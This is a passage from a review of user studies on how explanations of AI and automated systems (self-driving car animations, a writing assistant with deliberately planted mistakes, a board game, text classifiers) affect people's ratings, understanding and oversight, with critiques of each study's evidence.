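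The evidence for explaining by purpose comes from a second analysis, in which the raters also judged how much each explanation referred to the car's goals, to other road users and to the road or traffic laws. References to goals predicted quality and trust best, whichever question the writer had been answering. This result is correlational, and the same people rated both content and quality, so someone who liked an explanation may have given it higher marks for everything. That can't fully explain the result, because it would also have raised the other two content ratings, which predicted quality less well.

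Many writers mentioned purpose without being asked to. Of the 361 plain descriptions, 138 contained phrases such as "in order to" or "waited to". The researchers told half of the writers that the blue car was driving itself. This did not affect how much purpose raters saw in the explanations or how good they found them.

Gyevnar and colleagues define a mechanistic explanation as one that cites earlier events, such as "it stopped because pedestrians were crossing." An operator would learn nothing from this about the car's sensors or software. The people who wrote the explanations couldn't have described these, because they had seen only an animation with no particular driving system behind it. Nobody could check whether "it wanted to keep the pedestrians safe" was true of the car. The study therefore compares two ways of describing traffic and provides little evidence about mechanistic explanations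 that describe a system's parts and causal steps.

The study also measured only how much people liked the explanations. In one scene, a ball rolls into the road and the car brakes before a child appears. Suppose the software actually brakes for any moving object wider than 20 centimeters. People would probably still rate "It braked in case a child followed the ball" higher than an explanation that stated this rule. But only someone who had read the rule would expect the car to brake hard for a plastic bag on the highway. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether purpose explanations help people predict what a vehicle will do.

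The low ratings for counterfactual explanations contradict earlier research, in which people found them more satisfying than causal ones and predicted the system better after reading them. Those experiments used very simple programs, such as one that decides whether a person is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people think of a car in traffic as having intentions, which a counterfactual such as "if the pedestrians had not been there" leaves out. The wording of their question may also have contributed, because it asked for changes to the scene and not to the car's action. A counterfactual about the action, such as "If it had not stopped, it would have hit them", makes the purpose obvious.

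### Knowing how a writing assistant works

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) measured what people did with a system after learning about it. They asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a job application letter in up to 20 minutes. OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 suggested ways to continue the text whenever the writer pressed a key. Without telling the participants, the researchers used a second request to the model to insert a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

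Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that gave the same instructions and also covered how the assistant worked. The longer video explained that a language model produces a list of likely continuations and that the platform filters the list before displaying it. It also explained how the writer's text and instructions affect the result.

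Rismani and colleagues call the mental models that these videos encourage "functional" and "structural", following Kulesza and colleagues. "Functional" means related to use, not purpose. The longer video gave a partial mechanistic explanation, but nobody learned about the assistant's purpose or the role of its parts. The experiment tests whether adding some explanation of the mechanism to a user guide helps.

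People who watched the longer video did learn from it, averaging 6.1 correct answers on a seven-question quiz, compared with 5.2 for the others. The largest difference was on the question of whether the platform filters suggestions, which 79% of the longer video's viewers answered correctly, compared with 21% of the others.

| Average result | How to use it | How to use it and how it works |
|---|---|---|
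| Share of suggestion requests that ended in an acceptance | 65% | 69% |
| Share of accepted suggestions with a planted mistake | 15% | 23% |
| Accepted mistakes per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Rating for ease of use (out of 5) | 3.9 | 4.4 |

Rismani and colleagues had predicted that people who knew how the assistant worked would supervise it better. Instead, these people accepted significantly more planted mistakes per word. A grammar checker also found significantly more errors in their finished letters than in the other group's, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The two groups' letters were about equally good in other respects, such as relevance, clarity and tone.

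Both groups exercised some oversight. Random choice would have led to picking a suggestion with a mistake about 40% of the time, and both groups averaged well below that. Most participants told interviewers that they had noticed the mistakes. Some avoided those suggestions, and others accepted them and corrected the text afterward.

The researchers tentatively attribute this to overtrust, meaning that people who felt they understood the assistant checked it less. The higher ratings for ease of use fit this explanation, although that difference was not significant after a correction for testing several ratings. The content of the longer video may also have contributed, since a viewer who hears that the platform filters its suggestions could reasonably assume that it removes bad ones. Nothing in the video helped people spot a misspelled word, which required only good English. The information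 was true but had little to do with the task, like the text about energon rings in Kieras and Bovair's control-panel research.

The evidence for harm is not strong. Two-thirds of the people who watched the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who watched the longer one. When the researchers adjusted for native language, the difference in accepted mistakes per word was no longer significant (p = 0.073). They did not report a similar adjustment for errors in the finished letters, which also include errors that people typed themselves. An earlier pilot study with eight people found the opposite result. Planted mistakes appeared in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked and in 22% of those accepted by the others.

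The safer conclusion is that knowing more about the assistant did not improve oversight. People can pass a quiz about how a system works and still be no better at catching its errors. Similarly, the air-traffic participants who found the faulty data still accepted bad advice.

### A board game taught by structure, by purpose or by both

None of these experiments separated structure and purpose and then deliberately combined them. Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Dual Nature*, did so with the board game Quarto!, which has 16 pieces, each tall or short, light or dark, round or square, and solid or hollow. Players take turns placing a piece on a four-by-four board, but the opponent chooses which piece. Whoever completes a line of four pieces that share a property wins.

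Five trained assistants, whom the participants took for fellow participants, explained the game in conversation without the game on the table. Some explanations focused on structure (the pieces, board and rules). Others focused on purpose, which the researchers understood broadly as goals, strategy and what makes the game interesting. The third kind covered both and linked them. For example, an explainer might say that because you choose your opponent's piece, a row of three tall pieces endangers you once only tall pieces are left.

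| | Structure | Purpose | Both, linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 36 | 35 | 33 |
| Share of the explainer's talk about structure | 72% | 26% | 44% |
| Share of the explainer's talk about purpose | 6% | 57% | 39% |
| Average length of conversation | 4.4 minutes | 8.6 minutes | 7.6 minutes |

The 104 participants then answered factual questions about the rules and strategy, and six questions that required them to apply what they knew to a position in the game. The group given explanations of structure and the group given explanations of purpose did about equally well on both tests. Terfloth and colleagues had expected the first group to have better factual knowledge and the second to play better. With about 35 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

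People who had heard the linked explanation applied their knowledge better than these two groups combined (p = 0.030), but did not do better on the factual questions (p = 0.349). The kind of explanation accounted for about 4.5% of the variation in how well people applied their knowledge.

The positive result is fragile. The difference was not significant when the three groups were kept separate (p = 0.087). The six questions also measured ability inconsistently, with a reliability of 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers reasonably excluded two people who had failed an attention check, but the main result is not significant if they are included (p = 0.111).

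The length of the explanations may also have contributed. Terfloth and colleagues argue against this because the explanations of purpose took just as long as the linked ones without producing the same benefit. Their argument works for that group but not for the people who heard about structure, who had only 4.4 minutes of conversation. Those people's scores for applying the rules were not significantly lower than those of people who had 7.6 minutes, so someone short of time might well choose the explanation of structure.

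It is also unclear whether the links helped. Choosing a good move takes knowledge of both the rules and the strategy. The participants who heard the linked explanation learned plenty about both, while each of the other groups learned less about one of them. Testing the links themselves would have required a fourth group that heard about structure and purpose without connections between them. The one relevant analysis found no relationship between how often a conversation switched between the two subjects and how well the participant did afterward. Ham and Yoon's work on plant displays is still the better evidence for explicit links.

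The Quarto! experiment is weak evidence about machine learning for reasons beyond sample size. The game's rules can be explained completely in a few minutes and determine what may happen in any position, whereas a trained network has no comparable set of rules. The game also can't fail to do what it is for, but operators most need an explanation when a system doesn't do what it is meant to do. Finally, the participants were learning to play, not to judge someone else's moves. A closer test would ask them to supervise a program that plays Quarto! well except when, say, the decisive property is hollowness. They might then need to know how the program chooses its moves, which they couldn't learn from the rules of the game.

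### What people want to know after a surprise

Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, studied which explanations people ask for, which is a separate question from which explanations help. They gave people scenarios in which a program classified texts, sometimes as expected and sometimes not, and asked what explanation they would like. One group chose from a list and another answered in their own words.

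When the program did what people expected, most wanted no explanation, and the rest preferred to hear which features of the text had led to the result. When the output was surprising, preferences changed and people agreed less with one another. Those who answered in their own words slightly favored an account of how the system's internal workings had produced the output, but those who chose from a list did not clearly favor one. Riveiro and Thill note that results in this field may depend on details such as the format of the question.

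This is the only one of the five studies in which "mechanistic" clearly refers to the inside of the system. The preference for mechanistic explanations after a surprise makes sense. If a routine check-up appears at the top of the radiologist's queue, she gains nothing from hearing that the program is there to bring urgent patients forward, because it has just failed to do that. She wants to know what went wrong and whether it will happen again.

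The difference between expected and surprising behavior may also help reconcile this study with the one on cars. The blue cars in the animations merged, gave way and braked for good reasons, so a purpose could explain everything they did. People might have valued references to goals much less if a car had stopped on an empty road.

An earlier study by the same researchers, *That's (not) the output I expected!* (2021), began from the finding that people explaining an event to each other often address what the listener had expected to happen instead. A program that did the same would first have to work out its user's expectations, which is hard because it usually can't observe them. Jönköping University's *How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations* describes a project, led by Riveiro, that tries to model such expectations and includes case studies with clinicians and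 teachers. Those participants would be closer to real operators than people reading about a text classifier.

A program that gave everyone the explanation they wanted might still not improve their understanding. A person who asks how the system works may get an account too long to use, or one that makes the system seem more reliable than it is. In the letter-writing experiment, the people who found the assistant easier to use also let more mistakes through.

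Preferences are a particularly poor guide when the output is not surprising. If the radiologist and the program both miss a faint fracture, the program's answer matches her expectation, so she doesn't ask for an explanation, although one might have made her look again. Anderson and colleagues recommend giving explanations on demand, so that people who don't need help aren't distracted, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made a similar suggestion about their price formula. That would reduce overload, but operators would receive explanations only for errors they already suspected.

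### The five comparisons side by side

The table lists what each study compared and which form of explanation did best on each measure. Only two studies, on the game-playing agent and the writing assistant, had people work with the output of a trained model.

| Study | Forms compared | Outcome measured | Which did best | Distance from real operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Attention maps, reward bars, both, neither | Descriptions of the agent | Both | Considerable: students watching a small game, though with a real trained agent |
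| | | Predictions of its next attack | No consistent winner | |
| Gyevnar and colleagues | Influences on a car, its goals, changes that would alter its action | Ratings of quality | Influences and goals, about equally | Great: viewers of animations with nothing to predict or control |
| Rismani and colleagues | Instructions for use, with or without an account of how the system works | Quiz about the system | With the account | Small: people using a real language model, but with planted mistakes and one short task |
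| | | Errors in finished letters | Instructions alone, on uncertain evidence | |
| Terfloth and colleagues | Structure, purpose, both with links | Factual questions | No clear difference | Very great: students learning a board game |
| | | Applying the rules to a position | Both with links, by a small and fragile margin | |
| Riveiro and Thill | No explanation, influential features of the text, internal workings | Preference after an expected output | No explanation | Great: people imagining scenarios, with no decision to make |
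| | | Preference after a surprising output | Internal workings, slightly, and only in free-text answers | |
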